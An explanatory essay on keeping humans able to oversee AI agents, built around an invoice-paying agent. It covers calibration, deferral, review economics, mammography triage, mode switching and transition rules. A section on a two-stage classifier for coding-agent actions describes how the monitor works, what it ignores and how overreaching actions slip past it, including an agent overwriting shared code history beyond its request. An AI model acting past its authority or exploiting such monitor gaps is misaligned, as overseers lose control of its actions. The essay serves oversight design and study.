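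Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. This is a much less convincing sign of lost ability, because someone who composes less of an essay has less to do while writing it, and because writing an essay is a different task from overseeing an agent.

The claim about AI agents is therefore still an extrapolation. Mitchell and colleagues don't report testing the same people's oversight before and after months of work with an agent, and they present the feedback loop as a possibility. Some overseers may improve with practice, though the fact that experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often is only weak evidence of that.

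Mitchell and colleagues respond to the common objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. This difference is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to oversee, but it doesn't show that people get worse at overseeing them.

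Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI decision aids often replace a person's own analysis when they should support it, which turns the person into a passive supervisor who may learn less. A company could test this by having half its staff analyse each case before seeing the AI's answer, then comparing how well both groups manage without the AI some months later.

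### Keeping people able to take over

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Mitchell and colleagues also want people to do the underlying work regularly without AI. The finance officer could match and pay 30 invoices by hand each month, which would take two hours at four minutes each.

Practice should include failures of the automation. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people tended to rely on an automated diagnosis without checking it properly, especially if they had never seen the aid fail. Trainers can't rehearse faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than only fixed responses. In one exercise, the officer could take over from a copy of the agent that had stopped halfway through a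 day's payments.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether people catch them. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. The company could reduce that risk by telling the officer in advance that some errors are tests, and pointing out the planted ones afterwards.

Other remedies are meant to keep people thinking during ordinary work. The officer could record a judgement on an invoice before seeing the agent's answer, so that the answer can't influence it. Doing this for all 600 invoices would use up most of the time the agent saves, so it makes more sense for the doubtful ones. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks and rotating people between work with and without AI.

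They suggest tracking how long people spend on each decision, because faster reviews of increasingly complex work may mean people are paying less attention. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target, since an officer who knows about the tracking can leave each request open for longer.

Training doesn't help if a failure leaves no time to use it. Bainbridge would have reliable automatic protection handle failures that develop within seconds. If no such protection is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. A person can take over if the process can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically so that nobody has to take over.

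Most of the company's suppliers can probably wait a day or two until the agent is working again. If it breaks down once every two years, monthly practice takes 48 hours for each breakdown, which is hard to justify only as preparation for breakdowns. But an officer who still handles invoices is also more likely to notice when something is wrong with one the agent has prepared.

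## Whether a system can tell when it needs a person

An officer who stays in practice can handle an awkward invoice if the agent passes it on. A fixed rule can flag a changed account number. When no rule covers a problem, the agent has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, and it won't pass the problem to a person if it is wrong but highly confident.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. For example, the agent might state, for each of the month's 600 invoices, how confident it is that it found the right purchase order, and the officer might later check them all.

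| Stated confidence | Invoices | Correct matches by a well-calibrated agent | Correct matches by an overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 396 (99%) | 372 (93%) |
| 90% | 100 | 90 (90%) | 75 (75%) |
| 70% | 60 | 42 (70%) | 33 (55%) |
| 50% | 40 | 20 (50%) | 14 (35%) |

If the officer had reviewed only the 200 invoices below 99%, the officer would have missed four of the well-calibrated agent's wrong matches and 28 of the overconfident agent's.

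An overconfident agent can still be useful if it ranks cases well. The one in the table is right less often when its confidence is lower, so the officer knows where to look first. After checking enough invoices, the officer could also learn to read "99%" as 93%. An agent that got 548 of 600 matches right and stated 91% confidence in each would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores wouldn't help the officer choose which invoices to check.

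A well-calibrated system can still do poor work. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model has no calibration error if it is always wrong and always states 0% confidence.

### How well language models judge their answers

On some tests, a language model's reported uncertainty can be a good guide to whether its answer is right. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), which used Brazilian university entrance exams, models got more than 90% of answers right when they reported little uncertainty.

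Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) that language models were overconfident on average, most of all on difficult tests, but underconfident on easy ones. Their confidence doesn't fall enough as the questions get harder, so it is least reliable where a person's help would matter most.

Forecasting is another weak point. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on prediction-market questions about real events. All five were overconfident, with average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 12 to 40 percentage points. Only one did better than a forecaster who gave the overall frequency as the answer to every question.

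A company can't find a well-calibrated model just by choosing the most accurate one. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models beat the human tester on a combined score for accuracy and calibration. More reasoning generally improved calibration in this test but made it worse in the forecasting test. Reasoning for longer can settle a multiple-choice question, but it may only produce more arguments for the first guess in a forecast.

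### Agents expect to succeed too often

An agent has to judge a series of actions rather than a single answer. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success | Success ranked above failure |
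|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column shows the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 50%, so these estimates were nearly useless even for deciding which solutions a person should check first.

The models ranked tasks slightly better before work started, at 53% to 64%, though the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the task depended on an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. After seeing a tidy solution, the reviewing agent estimated 82%, but the solution failed.

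Falling confidence during a task wasn't a useful warning either. Claude's confidence estimates fell over the course of 97% of tasks, and they fell slightly more in tasks it completed than in tasks it failed. An agent that called an engineer whenever its confidence dropped would call one during almost every task.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs instead of judging whether the solution was correct reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT, this lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so a simple correction to the estimates would have worked better. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad solutions than for good ones, but again the difference could be due to chance.

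Newer models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances on command-line tasks before starting, and all overestimated them by 13 to 41 percentage points, with a small model overestimating the most. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to resolve 87 open conjectures in geometry. It greatly overestimated its chances, but more often than not it gave higher probabilities to the conjectures it resolved than to those it didn't. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found agents' confidence useful for ranking cases, but not as a probability unless someone first corrects the scale.

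Training can help a system tell when it needs a person. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched the eventual result, and it became better at recognising early which tasks it would fail. It did not clearly learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail. The improvement appeared in text-based simulated environments, and a test with online shopping was inconclusive.

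An agent with an excellent record on ordinary invoices may still be confidently wrong about the €9,200 one. A thief who wants a false invoice to look real will copy the features that normally justify high confidence.

### When the person would do better

The simplest way to use an agent's confidence is to set a threshold, such as calling the officer whenever its confidence is below 80%. But low confidence shows only that the agent may be wrong, and the officer may be no more accurate on the same case.

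Suppose a smudged delivery note could belong to either of two orders. The agent has 70% confidence in its choice, and the officer, looking at the same note, would be right 65% of the time. The agent also has 95% confidence that a changed account number is genuine, but the officer could find out almost for certain by calling the supplier. If the agent refers only decisions with confidence below 80%, the officer will see the delivery note but not the account number.

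*Deferral* is a system's decision to leave a case to a person. In learned deferral, the system uses past cases to estimate whether the person would do better than it would. It would keep the smudged note and pass the account number to the person. Computer scientists have worked on the idea since at least *Predict Responsibly* (2017).

Google DeepMind (2023) describes CoDoC, a system that chooses between an AI tool's reading of a medical image and a clinician's. To train it, researchers need the tool's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. In one hypothetical scenario using British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25%.

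Another system makes a similar choice for liver disease. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the AI model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Dividing the cases between them on that basis reduced the number that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

To learn when to defer to a person, a system needs records of that person's mistakes as well as its own, and few companies know which payments their officer wrongly approved. The records also go out of date. An officer who was careful with ten cases a day may be much less careful with a hundred, so if the system sends more cases because the officer used to do well, it could make its estimate of the officer's accuracy wrong.

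### When a review is worth its cost

Whether to ask a person also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort a review would take. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and *d* the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake. On average, a review prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*.

The review itself costs *c*. The reviewer may also reject a good action, with probability *f*, which causes a loss of *V*. The chance that the action was good in the first place is 1 − *p*. A review therefore pays when

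*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *V*

Suppose a harmful action would cost a company $10,000, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. A review takes $5 of someone's time, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good actions, at a cost of $20 each. Review time and wrong rejections together cost an average of $5 + 0.999 × 0.05 × $20, or about $6, per action reviewed.

If 0.1% of actions are harmful and each harmful action costs the company $10,000, a reviewer who catches 80% of them prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $8 per review, which is more than the review costs. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, prevents an average loss of only $1.36. The reviewer's time alone costs $5 per review, so the company would lose money even if that reviewer never rejected a good action.

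The company should still ask the weaker reviewer, but only about the riskier actions. With the other figures unchanged, asking the better reviewer is worthwhile when at least one action in about 1,330 is harmful, while asking the weaker one is worthwhile when at least one in about 227 is harmful.

The calculation needs a more exact value of *p* than an agent can usually give. If one action in 100 is harmful, even the weaker reviewer prevents an average loss of $13.60, which is more than the review costs. If only one in 1,000 is harmful, the review costs more than it saves. If an agent reports "99% sure" for both kinds of action, the company can't tell which to review. The company would do better to estimate *p* from its records for each kind of action, such as first payments to a new account.

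DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested whether language models follow a simpler version of this rule, in which the person is always right. A review is then worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ *L*. If a mistake is four times as bad as a review, the model should ask for one whenever it is less than 75% sure.

Researchers gave eight models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or label a comment as toxic. Each model made a prediction, with a hint about how accurate such predictions were, and then chose whether to act or refer the case to a person. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to refer at an accuracy of about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so only at 91%. A line fitted to the choices of two other models suggests that they would mostly refer cases at any accuracy. Replacing one model with another from the same company could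 therefore greatly change how many cases reach a person, even if both are equally accurate.

Telling a model the costs and letting it reason improved its choices. With a four-to-one cost ratio, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, made almost no mistakes after training on worked examples. But the examples taught it to decide when to ask by taking the accuracy from the hint and doing the arithmetic, not how to find the accuracy itself. Without the hint, it invented accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%.

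### Dividing mammograms between AI and radiologists

The best evidence on dividing cases this way comes from breast screening. Many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although only about six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. AI can score each mammogram for risk, so radiologists can spend more time on the suspicious ones.

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes how the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

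The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a screening has found nothing. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, which rules out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit in advance.

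AI-supported screening also found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. This is strong evidence for giving low-risk cases less human attention. Because a radiologist read every examination, the results don't show whether low-risk cases could go without human review.

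*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial in which an AI cleared low-risk examinations with no human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Radiologists also read all 31,301 women's examinations in the standard way, so the trial compared both methods on the same women. The AI method reduced workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it called back 14.8% more women for further tests and so failed the trial's test on that measure.

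OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports 54 cancers that only the AI method found and 24 that only standard reading found. The AI had rated 11 of those 24 as low risk, so no radiologist reviewed them under that method. Standard reading found these 11, but in a clinic that relied on the AI alone, they might have been found only when the women developed symptoms or had their next screening.

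*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women in Germany. It tested a system that flags examinations the AI classifies with high confidence as either normal or suspicious. The AI labelled 56.7% of examinations as normal. When a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Those alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

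Radiologists using the system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back about as many women. They chose when to use it, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, although the researchers adjusted for differences between radiologists and cases. In a simulation where nobody read the "normal" examinations, the AI group still found 16.7% more cancers than the control group.

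A threshold can fail when conditions change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography AI at two British screening services, where it did not affect patients' care. The researchers had set its threshold using data from 2016. In 2023, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers changed the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

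The AI still ranked the examinations as well as before, so its ability to recognise cancer had not declined, but the same score no longer meant the same risk. The researchers could spot this quickly because the AI was recalling too many women. If it had recalled too few, the missed cancers might have taken years to appear.

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) observe in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* that researchers haven't settled how to choose the threshold below which nobody reads a mammogram. Screening is an unusually favourable case because it provides hundreds of thousands of similar images and a later diagnosis to check each answer against. An AI agent may do a different task every hour, and its users may never find out which results were wrong.

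### A separate judge

A company can have another model judge each of an agent's actions instead of relying on the agent's opinion of its own work. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, explains the design of the automated check that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

The agent can read files, and edit those in the user's project, without the check, because these actions can do little harm that the user couldn't undo. For riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, the check uses only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action seem fine, and the files and web pages the agent has read, which could contain an attacker's hidden instructions. But the check can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the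 user never named, the check can't distinguish a job the agent looked up from one it made up.

The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block an action, the second stage reasons step by step through the same information before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
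|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets through some actions that the first had rightly stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is harmful and costs $10,000. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage avoids about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more harmful action. The second stage is worthwhile if a false alarm costs more than about $13. A false alarm that only makes the agent try another method probably costs less, but one that interrupts an engineer may well cost more.

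The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These were real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions while trying to help. Such actions are harder to judge than obvious attacks because they usually serve the user's goal.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, and the agent tried to overwrite the project's shared history. The request was related to the action but didn't authorise it. In other cases, the check treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the check's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

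The officer could cause the same problem by writing, "Please sort out the Brandt Paper account." This might mean chasing a missing invoice, correcting the address or paying everything the company owes. More reasoning won't reveal which one the officer meant, because the answer isn't in the message. When it's unclear what the user wants, asking them a short question is likely to help more than using a second model. Anthropic's check instead sends a blocked action back to the agent to find a safer way, and escalates to a person only after repeated blocks.

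Using several models doesn't guarantee independent opinions either. Kaddour and colleagues asked three companies' models to predict, before each programming task, whether an agent would succeed. All three made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, mostly that the agent would succeed, but only 13% of the shared predictions were correct.

### How often to check a long task

An agent may also need a person at some point in a long task without being able to tell when. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a ten-step task has only about a 35% chance of having every step right. Checking every step would take a lot of time, but a user who checks only at the end may find that the second step was wrong and that the agent has to redo it and the eight steps after it.

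Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that chooses when users should check an agent's work. They first watched eight people use agents. Most checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the steps to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it, and the agent redid the work from there.

The model's inputs are the reliability of each step and the time it takes to confirm a result, inspect a step and redo one. It starts at the end of the task and works backwards. For each possible starting point, it calculates the expected time for checking next after one step, two steps and so on, then picks the option that takes the least time. In one five-step example, the first two steps are right 70% of the time and the others 85% or 90%. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the best times to check are after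 the second, third and fifth. The gap between checks gets longer where the agent is more reliable.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 48 people, using simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Thirty-nine participants preferred the model's checkpoints.

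Checkpoints saved time mainly when the agent made a mistake early, reducing the total time by about 29%. They saved only 2% when the mistake came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late. Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, so the saving would probably be smaller with an agent that usually gets everything right.

The model also assumes that a user who checks a result will notice if it is wrong. In the first study, participants missed a mistake in 5 of 40 trials. When a user misses a mistake at a checkpoint, the model treats every earlier step as correct, and the user may never look at those steps again.

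The model measures only time, so sending €9,200 to a thief counts the same as any other step that takes as long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest counting other kinds of harm as well, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems. For the invoice agent, that check belongs just before the payment goes to the bank, even if checking later would save a few seconds.

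## How a system should change from one mode to another

An invoice agent that needs close checking in January may need much less by June, and a software update in July could make close checking necessary again. The officer's workload also changes, from a quiet week to the last day of the financial year. The company therefore has to decide who may move the agent from one mode to another, and on what evidence.

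### Who should make the change

In adaptive automation the machine changes the mode, and in adaptable automation the person does. The main argument for adaptive automation is that people who need help are often too busy to arrange it. With adaptable automation, an officer with forty urgent queries would have to stop, open the settings and work out which payments to hand over.

Supporters of adaptable automation reply that people know the mode has changed when they change it themselves. People can also act on things the software can't measure, such as a rumour that a supplier is in trouble.

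In a third design, the machine proposes a change of mode and the person confirms it. For example, the agent might ask whether it can stop requesting approval for payments under €1,000, since the officer hasn't corrected one for three months. The officer doesn't have to notice when a change is appropriate, but has one more request to answer and may agree without thinking.

People seem to like this compromise. *Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning* (2026) showed 25 people three mock-ups of a study chatbot that adapts its emotional support. Eleven preferred the chatbot to make suggestions and leave control to the user, eight preferred it to adapt by itself, and six wanted to control it themselves. But they were judging mock-ups, and the men who supervised simulated drones in Fern and colleagues' experiment gave high ratings to tools that made their results worse.

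A system can also let either the person or the machine change the mode without the other's agreement. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, gave this power to a robot's operator and to software that tracked how well the robot was performing. In a simulation, people navigated better and reported less workload than when only the operator could switch. With a real robot, the operator's and the software's mode changes sometimes conflicted. Tessier and Dehais's "control guarantee" would prevent this by letting one side keep control once it had taken it.

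### What the comparisons show

In *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006) had people do several flight-related tasks at once. One task, keeping a moving cursor on target, alternated between manual and automatic control. In the first experiment, an adaptive system switched modes according to electrical signals from the participant's brain. In the second, participants turned on the automation themselves. Those with the adaptive system reported less workload and were more aware of the gauge settings, although only the difference in workload was significant in the researchers' draft of the study.

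Each experiment also had a comparison group that received the same pattern of switches without controlling it. According to the draft, people whose brain signals set the timing performed no better on the tasks than their comparison group. But among people inclined to be complacent about automation, those whose own signals set the timing were more aware of the situation. People who switched by hand did worse on one task than those who got the same switches without choosing them. Deciding when to switch evidently took effort. But each button press turned on automation for only ten seconds, so a minute of automation took six presses. That effort would matter little to an officer who changes the agent's mode twice a year.

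*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes US Air Force experiments with simulated drones. When people chose the level of automation for analysing images, they were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere but slightly slower with the images. Highly extraverted people tended to choose a level at which the machine acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people chose one that needed their consent. If a company lets each officer choose the level, its protection against theft may depend partly on the officer's personality.

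In another of these experiments, the automation changed according to performance for one group and at set times for the other. The groups didn't differ significantly in performance, but with only 24 people in all, the experiment was too small to show that the methods are equally good. Still, together with Bailey and colleagues' comparison groups, the result suggests that adaptive automation may help partly by varying the work, even when the changes don't match what people need.

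Calhoun (2022) later stated a preference for adaptable automation in the title of a paper, *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*. An experiment on computer menus, cited in *Say It or Grab It?* (2026), gives this preference some support. People worked faster with menus they could rearrange than with menus that rearranged themselves, and most preferred being able to rearrange them.

In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies comparing automation that changes modes with fixed automation or manual work. Automation that changes modes improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and reduced reported workload by about 0.5. The performance gain means that the average person using it did better than about 64% of people without it. In some studies people changed the mode and in others machines did, so the averages support changing modes but don't show whether people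 or machines should do it.

Whether the system or a person should change the mode probably depends most on how quickly the change has to happen. Automatic changes make sense for a pilot who is overloaded for thirty seconds. A company usually has days to decide whether an agent can pay invoices with less supervision.

### When the mode changes too often

Automatic switching can create a loop. When a pilot becomes overloaded, the system takes over a task. The pilot's workload then falls, so the system returns the task, which raises the workload again. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, tested how such switching affects people.

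In a study by Scallen and colleagues, six pilots managed fuel, watched gauges and kept a moving cursor on a target. The cursor task switched between automatic and manual control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The pilots tracked the cursor most accurately with the 15-second cycle, although the researchers conclude that very short cycles disrupt performance.

The evidence of disruption comes mainly from the pilots' own reports. They reported more time pressure and mental effort with the shortest cycle, although these differences fell just short of statistical significance. Of the five who answered the final questions in full, three said they couldn't do their best immediately after getting the task back. Tracking errors built up during longer manual periods, but the shortest cycle ended each manual period after 15 seconds. The experiment therefore suggests that frequent switching is tiring, but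 not that it makes people less accurate.

Scallen and colleagues recommend a minimum time between mode changes. This prevents the system from switching rapidly back and forth, but the rule needs an exception for emergencies.

### What should trigger a change

| Trigger | Example for the invoice agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An event | A supplier changes its bank details | Somebody has to think of the event in advance |
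| Low confidence | The agent is less than 90% sure of a match | The agent may be confident and wrong |
| Measured errors | Two of the last 100 payments were wrong | The harm has already happened, and some errors take weeks to appear |
| Conditions outside the tested range | An invoice arrives in a new currency | The system may not recognise that conditions have changed |
| The person's workload or state | The officer has 50 unanswered requests | The measurement may be misleading |

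In Johnson's analysis, triggers based on the person's state had the strongest benefits, and triggers based on performance had the weakest. Some people found performance triggers stressful, perhaps because losing control after a mistake feels like a reprimand. Performance is also hard to judge without knowing what the person is trying to do. Scallen and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance every good response a combat pilot might make, so software may classify an unusual but sensible manoeuvre as an error.

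Ruff and Calhoun found another problem with performance triggers. Their first system raised the level of automation when people did badly and lowered it when they did well. But the automation improved people's scores at the high level, which made the conditions for lowering it harder to meet. The level therefore tended to stay high, where people are more likely to stop checking. The researchers corrected this by making the level easier to lower than to raise.

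Workload triggers and error triggers can also conflict. Suppose the officer is overloaded on the last day of the quarter, which is a reason to give the agent more freedom, but the agent has also made a run of wrong payments, which is a reason to give it less. Approval would send more requests to someone who can't read them, while exception handling would let a faulty agent continue. The company should stop the payments until the officer has time or somebody has repaired the agent.

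### Strasbourg, 1992: one number with two meanings

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 hit high ground while approaching Strasbourg, France, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to Olson, the crew tried to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. The intended angle was probably 3.3 degrees rather than 3.0, because the display showed 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and 3,300 feet a minute as "-33".

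At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 800 feet a minute. At 3,300 feet a minute, an aircraft 3,000 feet up reaches the ground in 55 seconds instead of nearly four minutes. The mix-up is an inference, because both pilots died, but it fits the steep descent.

Mode confusion explains much more here than at Nagoya, where the captain had identified the mode. Olson links such errors to displays that don't catch the pilot's attention and to mode changes the pilot didn't command. A pilot who doesn't know the mode has changed has no particular reason to check the display.

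The finance officer could make a similar mistake by doing nothing. Suppose the officer opens Friday's list of payments, sees one that looks odd, and closes the list, planning to deal with it on Monday. Under approval, the payment would wait. But if the agent moved from approval to monitoring on Thursday and the officer missed the message, the payment will go out at four o'clock.

Using different modes for different tasks may increase the risk of mode errors. In some of the drone experiments, people assigned tasks to drones and then planned the drones' routes. They did better when both jobs had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors. A company that gives each kind of payment its own mode can control the agent more precisely, but the officer has more to remember.

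### Announce, show and confirm

The system should announce a change before it takes effect and give the reason. For example, it could tell the officer, "From Monday, payments under €5,000 to known accounts will go out unless you stop them. You have not had to correct any of the last 500." This is better than "Switching to monitoring", which requires the officer to remember what monitoring means.

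The current mode should stay visible after the change. The payment list could show it beside each item, as "will be sent at 16:00 unless you stop it" or "will not be sent until you approve it". This reduces the problem of mixed modes, since the officer doesn't have to remember which rule covers which payment.

The system needs confirmation that a person has taken over. Pilots confirm a handover aloud, with one saying "I have control" and the other replying "you have control". Sending a notification isn't enough, because a phone can receive one while its owner is asleep. The officer could confirm by opening the list of unfinished payments and accepting responsibility for it. Until then, the agent should keep those payments on hold.

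### When nobody is ready

An automated system that is struggling may still perform better than a person who isn't ready to take over. Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 kilometres an hour while the driver watches a film, and heavy rain begins to blur its cameras. If the car hands over the controls at once, nobody will be steering. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, some drivers took up to 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency, and this car would travel almost 900 metres in that time. The car should slow down, keep steering and request help while its cameras can still detect the road.

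SAE International, an engineering standards body, makes this distinction in J3016, its standard for driving automation:

| SAE level | Who drives | If the system can't continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The person drives or supervises constantly, even if the car steers and brakes | The person must already be paying attention |
| 3 | The car, in certain conditions | A person must be ready to take over on request |
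| 4 | The car, in certain conditions | The car reaches a safe state without a person |
| 5 | The car, wherever a person could drive | The car reaches a safe state without a person |

The standard calls the safe state a "minimal risk condition". Some Level 3 cars can also stop by themselves if the driver doesn't respond, but Level 3 doesn't guarantee this. A Level 3 car that drives very well can therefore still depend on a driver who hasn't watched the road for an hour.

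Monitoring the invoice agent resembles Level 2, because it protects the company only while the officer is paying attention. An agent that holds all its payments when it runs into difficulty is closer to Level 4. Holding payments is usually safe for a few days. A car has fewer safe options, and the robotaxis that stood still during the San Francisco blackout became a hazard to other people.

### A transition table for the invoice agent

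The table below covers one kind of action, payments under €5,000 to known suppliers at account numbers on file. The agent starts in approval mode. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Change | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to monitoring | 500 payments in a row without an error, over at least two months | The system proposes and the officer confirms |
| Monitoring to exception handling | 3,000 payments in a row without an error, over at least six months | The system proposes; the officer and the finance director confirm |
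| Monitoring or exception handling to approval | Two errors in the last 100 payments, a new model or a new task | The system, at once |
| Any mode to a complete stop | A payment to an account number that nobody has confirmed, or records that disagree with the bank statement | The system, at once; only the officer can restart payments |

The machine can tighten supervision by itself, but only people can loosen it, because an unjustified move away from approval can cost the company money, while an unnecessary return to it takes some of the officer's time.

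When errors occur during exception handling, the agent returns directly to approval, skipping monitoring. If the officer is away when the change happens, the payments wait for approval, whereas under monitoring they would go through.

A single error doesn't change the mode, but it sets the count of good payments back to zero. This leaves a wide gap between the conditions for loosening and tightening, which engineers call hysteresis. Similarly, a heating thermostat might switch on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it doesn't keep switching on and off around 20.

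Suppose the company used one threshold for both directions, choosing approval after any batch of 100 payments with two or more errors and monitoring after any other batch. An agent that gets 1% of payments wrong has a 26% chance of making at least two errors in a batch. With six batches a month, the mode would change about twice a month even though the agent's error rate stayed the same. Under the rules in the table, the same agent would soon return to approval and then make about 15,000 payments on average, which takes two years, before getting 500 right in a row by luck.

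Several recent designs for AI agents also restrict an agent faster than they give it more freedom. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows an agent to be demoted more quickly than it is promoted, and suggests hysteresis or a waiting period to prevent repeated changes. Under this design, even a higher spending limit can count as a promotion, because the agent may then do something it couldn't do before. The company should therefore require new evidence before raising the €5,000 limit, even if the mode stays the same.

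### How many good payments are enough

The figures of 500 and 3,000 come from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If an agent gets a share *p* of its payments wrong, the chance that it makes *n* payments without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

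After 500 payments without an error, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.6%. At 600 payments a month, that could still mean three or four wrong payments every month. The company would need 3,000 error-free payments to lower the limit to 0.1%, or about seven wrong payments a year. If one payment had been wrong, it would need about 4,700.

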